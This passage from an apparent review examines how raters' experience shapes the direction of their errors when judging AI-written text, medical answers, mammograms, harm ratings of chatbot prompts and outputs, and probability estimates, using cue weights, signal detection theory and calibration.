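| Original but hard to follow | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 (−0.9) | 4.1 (+0.6) |
| Good at both | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 (0) | 4.0 (0) |

Juniors overrate the first answer, which is smooth but stale, and underrate the second. Seniors do the reverse. A researcher who tested them only on smooth, stale answers would conclude that juniors are lenient and seniors are harsh. If the test had equal numbers of the first and second kinds of answer, each group's errors would average zero, even though every rating was wrong.

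When raters weight criteria wrongly, their errors can change sign from one item to the next, and they don't cancel in comparisons. These errors differ from the constant severity that language testers find in some examiners, who mark every candidate down.

The MFA readers' choices fit the model well. The same people leaned against AI text by 1.01 in the first round and toward it by 0.31 in the second, so they were responding to a change in the writing and can't have had a fixed aversion to AI text. The shift was even sharper for GPT-4o alone. MFA readers chose its excerpts 19% of the time when it worked from a prompt and 58% of the time after fine-tuning, while general readers chose them 62% and 70% of the time. The fine-tuned round covered only 30 of the 50 authors, so a little of the shift might come from the choice of authors.

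Readers' judgments in the second round also varied widely by the author being imitated. With the two groups combined, readers judged the AI text closer to the original style in 99% of comparisons for Roxane Gay but only 18% for Tony Tulathimutte.

### Evidence for different weights

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, estimated how much weight readers give to different features of a text. They combined five earlier studies in which 101 people had rated 1,471 short stories and film synopses, some written by AI and some by humans. For each text they computed 17 features, including sentence length, readability, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and variation in emotional tone.

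They then built a separate model of each reader:

1. They rescaled the reader's scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.
2. They formed pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently.
3. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the reader's favourite in each pair from the differences in the features.
4. They extracted how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

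Finally, they sorted the readers into two clusters by these contributions, without using information about who was an expert. Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most critics and professional writers into the other, while literature students were spread across both. For the mainly lay cluster, the most informative features included sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and readability. For the mainly expert cluster, they included variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone.

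A random forest shows how much a feature matters but not whether the reader likes or dislikes it, so its importance scores are not quite weights in the sense of the formula. Marco and colleagues inferred the direction from the texts each group favoured, and concluded, for example, that experts liked a less cheerful, more varied tone. Random forests also predicted preferences better than a simple weighted sum, which suggests that readers don't just add features up. A reader might, for instance, enjoy long sentences in a lively passage but dislike them in a dull one.

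The bigger difficulty is that each of the five studies used only one kind of rater. Business students preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons, literature students in 23.0%, and critics and writers in 13.1% and 2.2% in two separate studies. The texts also differed between studies, so expertise may not explain the steep decline. The business students compared texts by a small language model with texts by average writers. One group of critics compared GPT-4 with the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron, and the other compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from *The New Yorker*. Business students might well have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too.

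The same problem affects the clusters, because readability can't help predict choices in a study whose texts are all about equally readable, however much the readers care about it. Some of the difference between lay and expert readers could therefore come from differences between the collections of texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is stronger on this point because both groups judged the same pairs. It shows that trained and untrained readers differ, and Marco and colleagues' analysis offers a plausible but less secure account of which features they differ over.

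Even the experts sometimes relied on the cues that lay judges favoured. After the smaller experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred excerpts were AI-written. One admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more unusual one.

### Senior doctors who gave higher ratings

In medicine, facts limit how much ratings can reasonably differ. Even so, Lahat, Sharif and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing Generative Pretrained Transformers (GPT) in Clinical Decision-Making* that senior physicians rated answers more leniently than residents (doctors still in specialist training), although one might expect experienced doctors to be stricter because they know more about what can go wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 176 questions about internal medicine, emergency medicine and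 medical ethics. Four senior physicians and four residents scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, using a written guide to what each score meant.

| Criterion | GPT-4: residents | GPT-4: seniors | GPT-3.5: residents | GPT-3.5: seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Relevance | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Clarity | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Benefit to decisions | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
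| Completeness | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The seniors' averages were higher in all ten comparisons, each with a p-value below 0.001. The p-values were calculated with individual ratings as the sample, but only eight people gave those ratings. One harsh resident could have produced much of the gap. If three residents had averaged 4.7 on GPT-4's accuracy, just like the seniors, and the fourth had averaged 3.1, the residents' mean would be the 4.3 in the table. The residents' scores were more spread out (a standard deviation of 0.9, against 0.5 for the seniors), which is consistent with one harsh rater, but the published averages combine all four residents.

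The seniors also had only a few more years of practice than the residents. They had finished their residency two to four years earlier, and the residents were in the last stage of theirs.

Lahat and colleagues suggest that seniors gave higher scores because they had more experience with complex cases, knew the research and guidelines better and were better at critical analysis. But the same explanation would have fit equally well if the seniors had given lower scores. The researchers had expected residents to rely more on guidelines, which suggests a more specific possibility. A resident who checks an answer against a guideline will notice a missing step, whereas a specialist may fill it in without thinking. This untested explanation would fit the large gaps on benefit and completeness, but not the equally consistent gaps on relevance and clarity.

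Raters scored the answers without an agreed score for each one, so it's unclear which group was closer to the truth.

### Residents with reference answers

In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), seven radiology residents at a Berlin hospital, all co-authors of the paper, rated answers by DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-o1 to 27 written questions. For each question, they had a reference answer that two experienced radiologists had reviewed. The residents scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including correctness and how well the answer would help someone learn.

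Four of the seven raters, in their second year of training, counted as juniors, and the other three, in their third or fifth year, as seniors. Across both models, the juniors' scores averaged 4.15 and the seniors' 4.08, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The juniors gave the higher average on seven of the nine criteria, but none of these differences was significant either.

In separate analyses of each model, juniors and seniors rated DeepSeek-R1 about equally, but juniors gave ChatGPT-o1 a higher overall average than seniors did (3.81 against 3.63, p = 0.02). The largest difference was on the structure of ChatGPT-o1's answers, which juniors rated 4.00 and seniors 3.57. ChatGPT-o1 was the weaker model in this study, averaging 3.73 against DeepSeek-R1's 4.51. When both groups rate an answer as excellent on nearly every criterion, weighting the criteria differently barely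 changes its overall score, so effects of experience should be easier to see in answers of mixed quality. This evidence is tentative because the study had only seven raters.

The reference answers may have brought the two groups' ratings closer together, because a second-year resident who is given the right diagnosis doesn't need to know it already. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that their structured scoring guide made ratings more consistent. They also warn that the residents may all have missed subtle errors that a fully trained radiologist would have caught, in which case both groups' ratings would be too generous.

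Their other results show how much the choice of weights could matter. Only ChatGPT-o1 answered six further questions that included a medical image, and it often got them wrong. For example, it mistook a slipped disc for an infection of the spine. Its average for correctness was 2.26, compared with 4.19 on the written questions. Yet the residents rated the image answers higher for depth of explanation, at 3.98 compared with 3.15.

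If raters had to combine these two criteria into a single score, someone who gave correctness 80% of the weight would score the written answers 3.98 and the image answers 2.60. Someone who gave it 20% would score them 3.36 and 3.64, and so would prefer the image answers even though they were more often wrong. The image answers score higher when correctness gets less than about 30% of the weight. Eminovic and colleagues didn't ask for a combined score or compare how juniors and seniors would have weighted the criteria, so it is unknown whether experience moves raters across that threshold.

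### How many errors three doctors found

The doctors who judged answers in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) differed much more in experience. One was a beginner with 1 year of professional experience, one was an advanced doctor with 4 years, and one was an expert with 23 years. The study used 70 real questions, mostly about individual patients, that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hanover. Each doctor judged the answers that the centre's physicians had given and those from ChatGPT-3.5, so that the two sets could be compared.

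| Judgment | Beginner (1 year) | Advanced (4 years) | Expert (23 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers flagged as containing an error, out of 70 | 32 | 23 | 39 |
| Physicians' answers flagged, out of 70 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Difference | 28 | 18 | 27 |
| Median score for ChatGPT's language (1–5) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Median score for physicians' language (1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Krichevsky and colleagues write that the number of errors found reflected the evaluators' expertise. The expert flagged the most answers from both sources, but the beginner flagged nine more of ChatGPT's answers than the advanced doctor did, so the number doesn't rise steadily with experience.

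The expert flagged 7 more of ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did, and 8 more of the physicians'. The expert's median scores for language were also one point lower for both sources. The expert seems to have applied a stricter standard, or noticed more problems, about equally for both sources, which resembles constant severity more than a change of weights. The advanced doctor was easier than the beginner on ChatGPT but not on the physicians.

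A rater who flags more errors isn't necessarily a better judge. The study had no independent list of errors, and the three doctors had low agreement on which answers contained one (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486, where 1 is perfect agreement). The doctors also sometimes counted missing information as an error. Experience may matter especially for omissions, because a reader has to know that an answer should include a warning to notice that it's missing. The three most important mistakes that a separate reviewer picked out of the physicians' answers were all omissions, such as not mentioning a raised risk of bleeding. Those from ChatGPT's answers were false statements, including a description of Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

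Experience made no difference to the overall comparison. All three doctors gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 for quality of information and ChatGPT's a median of 2, and they preferred the physicians' answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases. The cue-weight model predicts this, because raters will prefer an answer that is better on every feature whatever the weights are. However, ChatGPT's answers were longer, with a median of 186 words against 77, and the doctors could tell which answers were ChatGPT's in all but one of their 210 judgments without being told. Their opinions about AI could therefore have influenced any of the ratings. All three doctors also co-wrote the study.

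With one person at each level, the effect of 23 years of experience can't be separated from the habits of the one doctor who had them. Seniority labels also differ between studies. A fifth-year resident counts as senior in Berlin, but Lahat and colleagues put final-year residents in the junior group. When ratings are ordered by years of practice, those from Berlin fall slightly during residency, and those from Lahat and colleagues rise just after it. In Hanover, the doctor with four years was the most lenient of the three toward ChatGPT. Because the specialties, questions and AI models all differed, these results can't be joined into a single curve, and they don't support a rule that doctors become either harsher or more generous toward AI answers as they gain experience.

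## Judgments of harm and risk

On harm scales, unlike quality scales, a strict rater usually gives higher numbers, so a positive signed error means the rater saw too much harm. Many harm judgments are yes-or-no flags, which allow only two errors: flagging a harmless item (a false alarm) and passing a harmful one (a miss). Radiologists face the same choice when they decide whether to recall a woman for further tests after a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. They can find out later who had cancer, while most people who rate chatbots have no such check, so much of the best evidence on the direction of errors comes from radiologists.

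### Discrimination and threshold

A rater who flags many harmless answers may be bad at telling harmful from harmless, or may just need very little evidence before flagging. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology and radiology, separates these two explanations. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart. The threshold, written c, is the amount of evidence the rater needs. Both can be worked out from a simple model:

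1. Each item gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is. The impressions follow one bell curve for harmless items and another, equally wide but centred higher, for harmful items.
2. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′. With zero halfway between them, the centres lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2.
3. The rater flags every item whose impression is above c.
4. It follows that z(hits) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c. Here "hits" is the share of harmful items that the rater flags, "false alarms" is the share of harmless items that the rater flags, and z converts a rate into standard deviations (z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1).
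5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives c:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Only c determines which type of error has the higher rate. If c is 0, the rater misses harmful items at the same rate as they flag harmless ones, whatever d′ is. Both rates are 31% when d′ is 1 and 16% when it is 2, so better discrimination reduces both equally. The false alarm rate is higher than the miss rate when c is negative, and lower when c is positive.

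The number of errors depends on how common harm is as well as on the rater's error rates. When harm is rare, even a neutral threshold produces too many flags overall. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are harmful, and a rater has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. The rater will miss about 3 harmful answers but flag about 28 harmless ones.

### Twenty-eight radiologists

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave 28 radiologists the same 200 mammograms from a Barcelona screening programme. Thirty of the women had confirmed cancer, and the other 170 were still free of it two years later. Twenty-one of the radiologists read mammograms routinely, and the other seven read them infrequently or were still in training.

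The two groups caught nearly the same share of cancers, but the routine readers raised fewer false alarms. The table gives the published rates, with d′ and c calculated from them. It also splits the routine readers by age and by the share of their working time spent on breast imaging.

| Radiologists | Cancers flagged | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine readers | 84% | 44% | 1.15 | −0.42 |
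| Routine readers | 85% | 34% | 1.45 | −0.31 |
| Routine, under 45 | 90% | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 |
| Routine, over 45 | 81% | 32% | 1.35 | −0.21 |
| Routine, under 25% of time on breast imaging | 78% | 30% | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| Routine, over 25% of time on breast imaging | 86% | 35% | 1.47 | −0.35 |

Both main groups flagged too many women. Of the 200 women, 30 had cancer, but on average the non-routine readers flagged 100 and the routine readers flagged 83. Their biases, calculated as the share of women flagged minus the share with cancer, are +35 and +27 percentage points.

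These figures are higher than they would be in ordinary screening. About 60 of the 170 cancer-free mammograms were ones that the original screening had wrongly recalled, so they were unusually easy to mistake for cancer. Flagging too many mammograms may also be sensible, because a recall leads only to more tests, while a missed cancer can be fatal.

The two groups may have had the same attitude to risk, even though the routine readers leaned less toward recall. In the model, an impression right at the threshold is e^(c × d′) times as likely to come from a woman with cancer as from a woman without. This ratio is 0.62 for the non-routine readers and 0.64 for the routine ones. Multiplying it by the odds of cancer in the sample (30 to 170) gives about a 10% chance of cancer for both groups. So both acted as if they would recall any woman whose chance of cancer was above 10%. The routine readers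 raised fewer false alarms mainly because they were better at identifying those women.

For age, by contrast, the same calculation gives a cut-off of about 7% for routine readers under 45 and 12% for those over 45, so the older radiologists needed more evidence. After Molins and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, the older group still had higher specificity (the share of cancer-free women they correctly cleared), with an odds ratio of 1.33. Their overall accuracy was the same as the younger group's.

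Specialisation had the opposite effect. Radiologists who spent more of their time on breast imaging flagged more women, both with and without cancer. A researcher who measured experience by age would conclude that experienced radiologists have a higher threshold, while one who measured it by time spent on breast imaging would conclude that they have a lower one. Among routine readers, neither the number of mammograms they interpreted each year nor their years of reading them made a significant difference to either kind of error.

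### Trainees who missed more cancers

The less experienced group's problem was false alarms in Barcelona but misses in Australia. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, tested 35 people on 30 cases with calcifications, small specks of calcium that are usually harmless but can indicate cancer. Six final-year trainees, who had been reading mammograms for seven months on average, caught 53.3% of the cancers. Nine radiologists with up to ten years' experience caught 72.2%.

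Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was the only measure on which experience groups differed significantly. If the two groups' false-alarm rates were equal, the trainees would be worse at recognising cancer (d′ about 0.5 lower) and, unlike the non-routine readers in Barcelona, less inclined to flag (c about 0.25 higher).

The studies may disagree because they used different types of image, though this is a guess. Novices may overlook suspicious specks when there are only a few to find, but worry about all the odd, harmless features in a mammogram that has many. The Australian result is also uncertain, because it is based on only ten cancers and the groups differed by about two cancers per person. Lewis and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

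Their results by workload resemble Barcelona's results by specialisation. People who read 101 to 200 cases a week correctly cleared 58.8% of the cancer-free women, compared with 74.6% for those who read up to 20. The busier readers also caught more cancers (68.8% against 59.2%), although this difference could be due to chance. From these rates, c is about −0.13 for the busier readers and +0.21 for the less busy ones, so the first group leans towards reporting cancer and the second towards clearing the case. The busier readers' d′ is no better, at about 0.7 against 0.9.

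### An instruction can move the threshold

Raters' thresholds also depend on their instructions. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five experienced breast radiologists read the same 200 cases, 20 of them cancers, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall any number of women in the first session, at most 30 (15%) in the second, and at most 20 (10%) in the third.

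| Recall allowed | Median sensitivity | Median specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.72 | +0.02 |
| 15% | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.79 | +0.51 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.77 | +0.76 |

The limit moved c by about 0.74 and hardly changed d′. By comparison, c differed by only 0.11 between the routine and non-routine readers in Barcelona. Individual habits also mattered. With no limit, c ranged from −0.35 to +0.25 among these five radiologists, although all had at least nine years' experience.

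Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues conclude that tighter recall limits made the radiologists perform worse, partly because another measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.84 to 0.75. This drop may come from how they collected the data. The radiologists gave confidence scores only to cases they recalled, so fewer recalls left more cases unranked. When the only information is whether a reader recalled each case, the area is the average of sensitivity and specificity. At the 10% limit that is (0.55 + 0.95)/2 = 0.75, the reported figure. The radiologists could probably still recognise cancer as well as before, but needed a stronger suspicion to recall a case.

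All five went through the sessions in the same order, so practice could have played some part. Even so, junior and senior raters need the same instructions in any comparison, because a difference in instructions can easily look like an effect of experience.

### Exposure to abuse, education and harm scores

Ratings of AI harm can rarely be checked against an independent test, as a diagnosis can be checked against a biopsy. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people through Prolific, and each rated 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The prompts were requests that someone might send to an AI model, not a model's answers. An AI model had written versions of each request at different levels of harm, and the researchers deliberately kept many borderline ones.

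People who reported more experience of online toxicity gave the prompts higher harm scores, as did people who used social media more. People with more education gave lower scores. Whether experts see more or less harm therefore depends on whether expertise means education or exposure to toxicity.

Neither exposure to online abuse nor education is a fair stand-in for skill at judging harm. Someone who has seen a lot of abuse online may recognise a veiled threat that others would miss. But seeing abuse isn't the same as practising how to judge it, and it doesn't come with feedback on whether a judgment was right. Causation could also run the other way, if people who are quicker to see something as toxic also report having seen more toxic content. Education is even less closely related to the skill. A doctorate in chemistry might help someone judge a request about explosives, but not one about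 self-harm.

The effects are also small. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in scores, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children. Including interactions between traits raised the 2.3% to 6.9%. The statistical model allowed for differences between prompts but not for each person's general tendency to score high or low, so it treated 150 scores from one person as 150 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of education. This makes the effects of traits look more certain than a sample of 100 people can justify.

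Li and colleagues also told people to use their own values and judgment, so there is no reference value against which either group's scores could be too high or too low.

### Inconsistent raters scored harm lower

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference when they reanalysed the same 100 people's scores for consistency. They compared each person's scores for prompts with similar meanings. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons between prompts that the researchers considered equivalent.

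The less consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across all 100 raters, inconsistency and average harm score correlated at −0.65. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also shifts the average score by more than 13 points, but 13.19 is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

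Ghafouri and colleagues' result doesn't show that novices underrate harm, because they didn't measure how long people had worked as raters or what they knew about safety. Their measure of inconsistency can't substitute for a measure of experience, since a newcomer can apply a simple rule very consistently and a veteran can be careless or undecided. They found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

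The correlation doesn't show that inconsistent raters underrate harm either. There is no reference value, so they may be too lenient or the consistent raters may be too strict. Part of the correlation could also come from the limits of the scale, because someone who scores nearly every prompt at 90 or more, or nearly every prompt below 10, has little room to be inconsistent. This would produce a negative correlation only if more raters were near the top of the scale than near the bottom.

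Noise normally averages out, but here the noisier raters were also more lenient on average. A developer who keeps only the most consistent raters would therefore end up with a stricter group, perhaps without meaning to.

### Trained and lay raters on the same AI output

Two datasets from Google researchers contain judgments by both trained and lay raters on the same AI output.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A trust and safety expert and a crowd of 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 of these conversations. The researchers later excluded 19 of the crowd for poor-quality work. The crowd answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as unsafe.

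The researchers chose the conversations so that experts or lay raters had already labeled half of them unsafe. The share that each group flagged therefore doesn't show how readily that group flags conversations in general.

Any comparison of the expert with the crowd also depends on how one combines the crowd's judgments. Suppose 40% of the crowd would flag a conversation. A majority vote of 104 people will almost always label it safe, but one person picked at random from that crowd has a 40% chance of flagging it. If many conversations worry a sizeable minority, a single rater with no special training will flag more of them than a majority vote does. Each conversation also has only one expert judgment, so the data can't show how much trust and safety experts disagree with each other.

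Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found in *Whose View of Safety?* that trained raters were less likely than lay raters to see certain harms in AI-generated images. Five "policy raters", trained in safety guidelines, judged each of 1,000 images together with its prompt. A group of 637 lay raters, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, then scored how harmful the same images were from 0 to 4. The majority of policy raters flagged 24% of the images. They missed many that the lay raters considered harmful because of bias, such as stereotypes about a nationality, but fewer of those the lay raters considered harmful because of sexual or violent content.

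The 24% results largely from how the researchers chose the images. They wanted disputed cases, so they favoured images on which the policy raters had disagreed with each other or with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. In the original collection, a majority of policy raters had flagged about 53% of the images. The researchers left out most of the images that everyone had called unsafe and kept 366 that all five policy raters had called safe. Choosing images this way and then asking new people about them tends to make the policy raters look lenient, even if both groups have the same threshold.

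Two other choices push in the same direction. Lay raters scored how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and the researchers used the higher score. The researchers also report how often the policy raters missed images that the lay raters flagged, but not how often the policy raters flagged images that the lay raters thought were fine, which is needed to calculate c.

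The finding about bias is more informative than the overall rate, because the same selection applied to all three types of harm. Recognising a stereotype often takes cultural knowledge, which safety training may not provide. Among the lay raters, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 bias images that a pool of everyone else would probably have marked safe. Rastogi and colleagues point out that they don't know the policy raters' demographics, so they can't separate the effect of training from that of background.

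The two groups were also doing different tasks. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the image ratings, for which trained raters applied prescribed guidelines and crowd raters reported their own perception. If the guidelines permit an image of a stereotype, a trained rater can therefore be correct to rate it "safe" even though a crowd rater is also correct to rate it "harmful".

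Mishra and colleagues show how much the choice of reference can matter. They measured whether higher scores from a demographic group went with a higher chance that the reference marked an image as unsafe. Using the same scores, they found that Latinx and East Asian groups did worst when the policy raters were the reference, while Black groups did worst when the reference was the rest of the crowd.

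### Why newcomers might err both ways

Research on hate speech suggests one mechanism, though it concerns posts written by people, not AI output. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) attributes over-flagging by crowd workers to "keyword-spotting," in which workers without proper training react to offensive words. It cites an earlier study in which crowd workers were more likely than experts to label a post as hate speech.

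In terms of the cue weights from the section on quality, these workers give too much weight to alarming words and too little to meaning. This would produce false alarms on posts full of slurs, for example when a post quotes slurs to criticise them. It would also produce misses on conversations where the harm is implicit, such as a politely worded answer that explains how to hurt someone. No one has tested this explanation on both kinds of material. A direct test would give trained and lay raters items in which wording and actual harm vary independently.

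Some studies of experts and novices can't show which group sees more harm. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), pairs of graduate students ranked three models' answers to the same prompt by harmfulness, and two of the researchers, acting as experts, ranked the answers to 85 of the prompts. The two sets of rankings had an overlap score of 0.66, where 1 means identical. But a ranking, like a comparison of two answers, doesn't show whether one group saw more harm overall. The students could also mark an answer as not harmful, which requires a threshold, and they considered between 49% and 61% of each model's answers harmful. Atil and colleagues don't give the corresponding figures for the experts.

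Raters may also disagree for reasons unrelated to harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from existing safety datasets in which raters seem to have judged the user's unsafe request instead of the model's safe response. Raters who make this mistake flag more responses and appear to have a low threshold, but explaining the task again might fix it. In other examples, the policy was unclear, as when a model refuses a request but then describes how to search for the answer. In still others, raters had different values about sexual content. More experience with the task might reduce mistakes about what to judge, but it wouldn't settle a difference in values.

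### Specialists don't share one threshold

The three psychiatrists described earlier disagreed on where to draw the line, and so have larger groups of clinicians, which makes it hard to use specialists' judgments as a common reference. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, ten clinicians took part in two calibration sessions before rating, but still found it hard to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety. They concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

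In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users with varying levels of suicide risk. They could rate each aspect of the chatbot's behaviour as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Of 229 disagreements, the most common type was between best practice and high potential for harm (27.5%), compared with 22.3% between best practice and suboptimal.

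A small difference in threshold would mostly produce disagreements between neighbouring categories. When one clinician chooses the top category and another the bottom one, they are more likely to be attending to different features of the reply. One might value its warmth and the way it keeps the person talking, while the other notices that it lacks a question about immediate danger. A single value of c can't describe this kind of disagreement, because which clinician is stricter may depend on the reply.

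## Estimates of probability

When a clinician flags a chatbot's reply, the flag doesn't show whether they thought harm was likely, or unlikely but too serious to risk. Asking for the chance of harm as a number separates how likely they think harm is from how much risk they will accept. Researchers can also check these numbers against death rates, accident records and later events. So far they have mostly done this with questions about diseases, helicopters and general facts, not with ratings of AI output.

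### Too high, too extreme or too narrow

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give the example of a weather forecaster: on the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain, it should rain on seven days in ten. Estimates can fail this test in several ways, and only the first of these three has a single sign:

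- Estimates can be too high on average. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance and 20 of them happen, the bias is +10 percentage points.
- Estimates can be too extreme. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 90% chance and 35 happen, then gives another 50 a 10% chance and 15 happen. The high estimates are 20 points too high and the low ones are 20 points too low, so the bias is zero.
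- Intervals can be too narrow. Suppose someone gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each. About 18 should contain the true value, but only 10 do. If the true value is above the range five times and below it five times, the person leans neither way.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In the second example, someone who gave all 100 events a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but their estimates wouldn't help anyone predict which events would happen.

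*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were reasonably well calibrated when they gave odds of up to 3 to 1. But when they gave odds of 100 to 1, which implies 99% accuracy, they were right only 73% of the time.

Confidence was higher than accuracy, but whether this is a positive bias depends on how the event is worded. Thirty percent of the participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide kills more Americans than suicide, when at the time suicide killed more. They greatly overestimated the probability that homicide was more common, and so underestimated the probability that suicide was more common by the same amount.

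### Rare and common causes of death

The questions came from a larger project, which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) describe in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They chose 41 causes of death, from botulism, which killed about 1 in 100 million Americans a year, to heart disease, which killed 360,000 in 100 million. In one experiment, they told people how many Americans died each year in motor vehicle accidents and asked them to estimate the deaths from the other 40 causes. People overestimated the deaths from rare causes and underestimated the deaths from common ones.

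People also made large errors about particular causes of death. In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered among the best-informed citizens in town, compared causes in pairs. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought strokes killed more.

A simple formula captures the general pattern:

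estimate = C × (true number / C)^b

C is the crossover point, where estimates are right on average, and b measures how strongly people respond to real differences. Every estimate is right if b is 1, but estimates move towards C if b is below 1. With illustrative values of b = 0.5 and C = 1,000, a cause that kills 10 people gets an estimate of 100, and one that kills 100,000 gets an estimate of 10,000. Someone who asked only about rare causes would conclude that people exaggerate danger, and someone who asked only about common causes would conclude that people underestimate it.

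Experience could change either number. A higher b would reduce errors at both ends, whereas a different C would change which items people overestimate.

Researchers disagree about where the errors about particular causes come from. Slovic and colleagues report that people's estimates closely followed the number of deaths from each cause that appeared in two newspapers, after controlling for the true numbers (partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85). They warn that influence could run in both directions, since newspapers also cover what readers already care about. *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, reports that deaths among people one knows matter more than media coverage. If so, doctors should be an interesting case, because they know of so many deaths.

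### Doctors and underwriters

Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risks of several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate, but both groups systematically overestimated the risks, though their patterns of overestimation differed. In both groups, people who had encountered more patients with a disease gave higher estimates for it.

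Experience may therefore have two opposing effects. Physicians know more about diseases, which should improve their estimates, but they also see mostly sick people, so a doctor who relies on memory may overestimate diseases that are common among patients. Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues suggest that experts and non-experts think in similar ways but make different errors because they have seen different things. The evidence is correlational, and people may overestimate some of the diseases they encounter often for other reasons.

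Life insurance underwriters judge the risk of death for a living, though more from files than from patients. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (2002), Wright, Bolger and Rowe compared them with university students. Both groups estimated the chance of dying from various conditions, and the chance that someone with each condition would die from it. They also estimated how many times more deadly one condition was than another.

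Both groups ranked the conditions in roughly the right order, but overestimated the chances of death and underestimated the ratios between conditions. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. According to the 2009 chapter, the students were no worse at estimating the chances directly, and the underwriters' clearest advantage was in judging ratios.

People can overestimate nearly every cause of death and still underestimate the differences between them. The formula above allows this if the crossover point, C, is higher than any true death toll on the list. With b = 0.5 and C increased to a million, a cause that kills 10 people gets an estimate of about 3,200 and one that kills 100,000 gets about 316,000. Both estimates are too high, but the judged ratio is 100 to 1 and the true ratio is 10,000 to 1. If underwriters judged ratios better than students, that would then mean they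 had a slightly higher b, while both groups still overestimated the tolls.

Experience did not reverse the overall sign of the errors in either study. It made physicians' errors smaller and changed which diseases they got most wrong, but it made little difference to underwriters.

Wright and colleagues attribute the underwriters' small advantage to the feedback they get. A decision to insure someone may not turn out badly until 20 years into a 25-year policy. In the meantime, firms assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues, a practice that would pass on any bias the seniors have.

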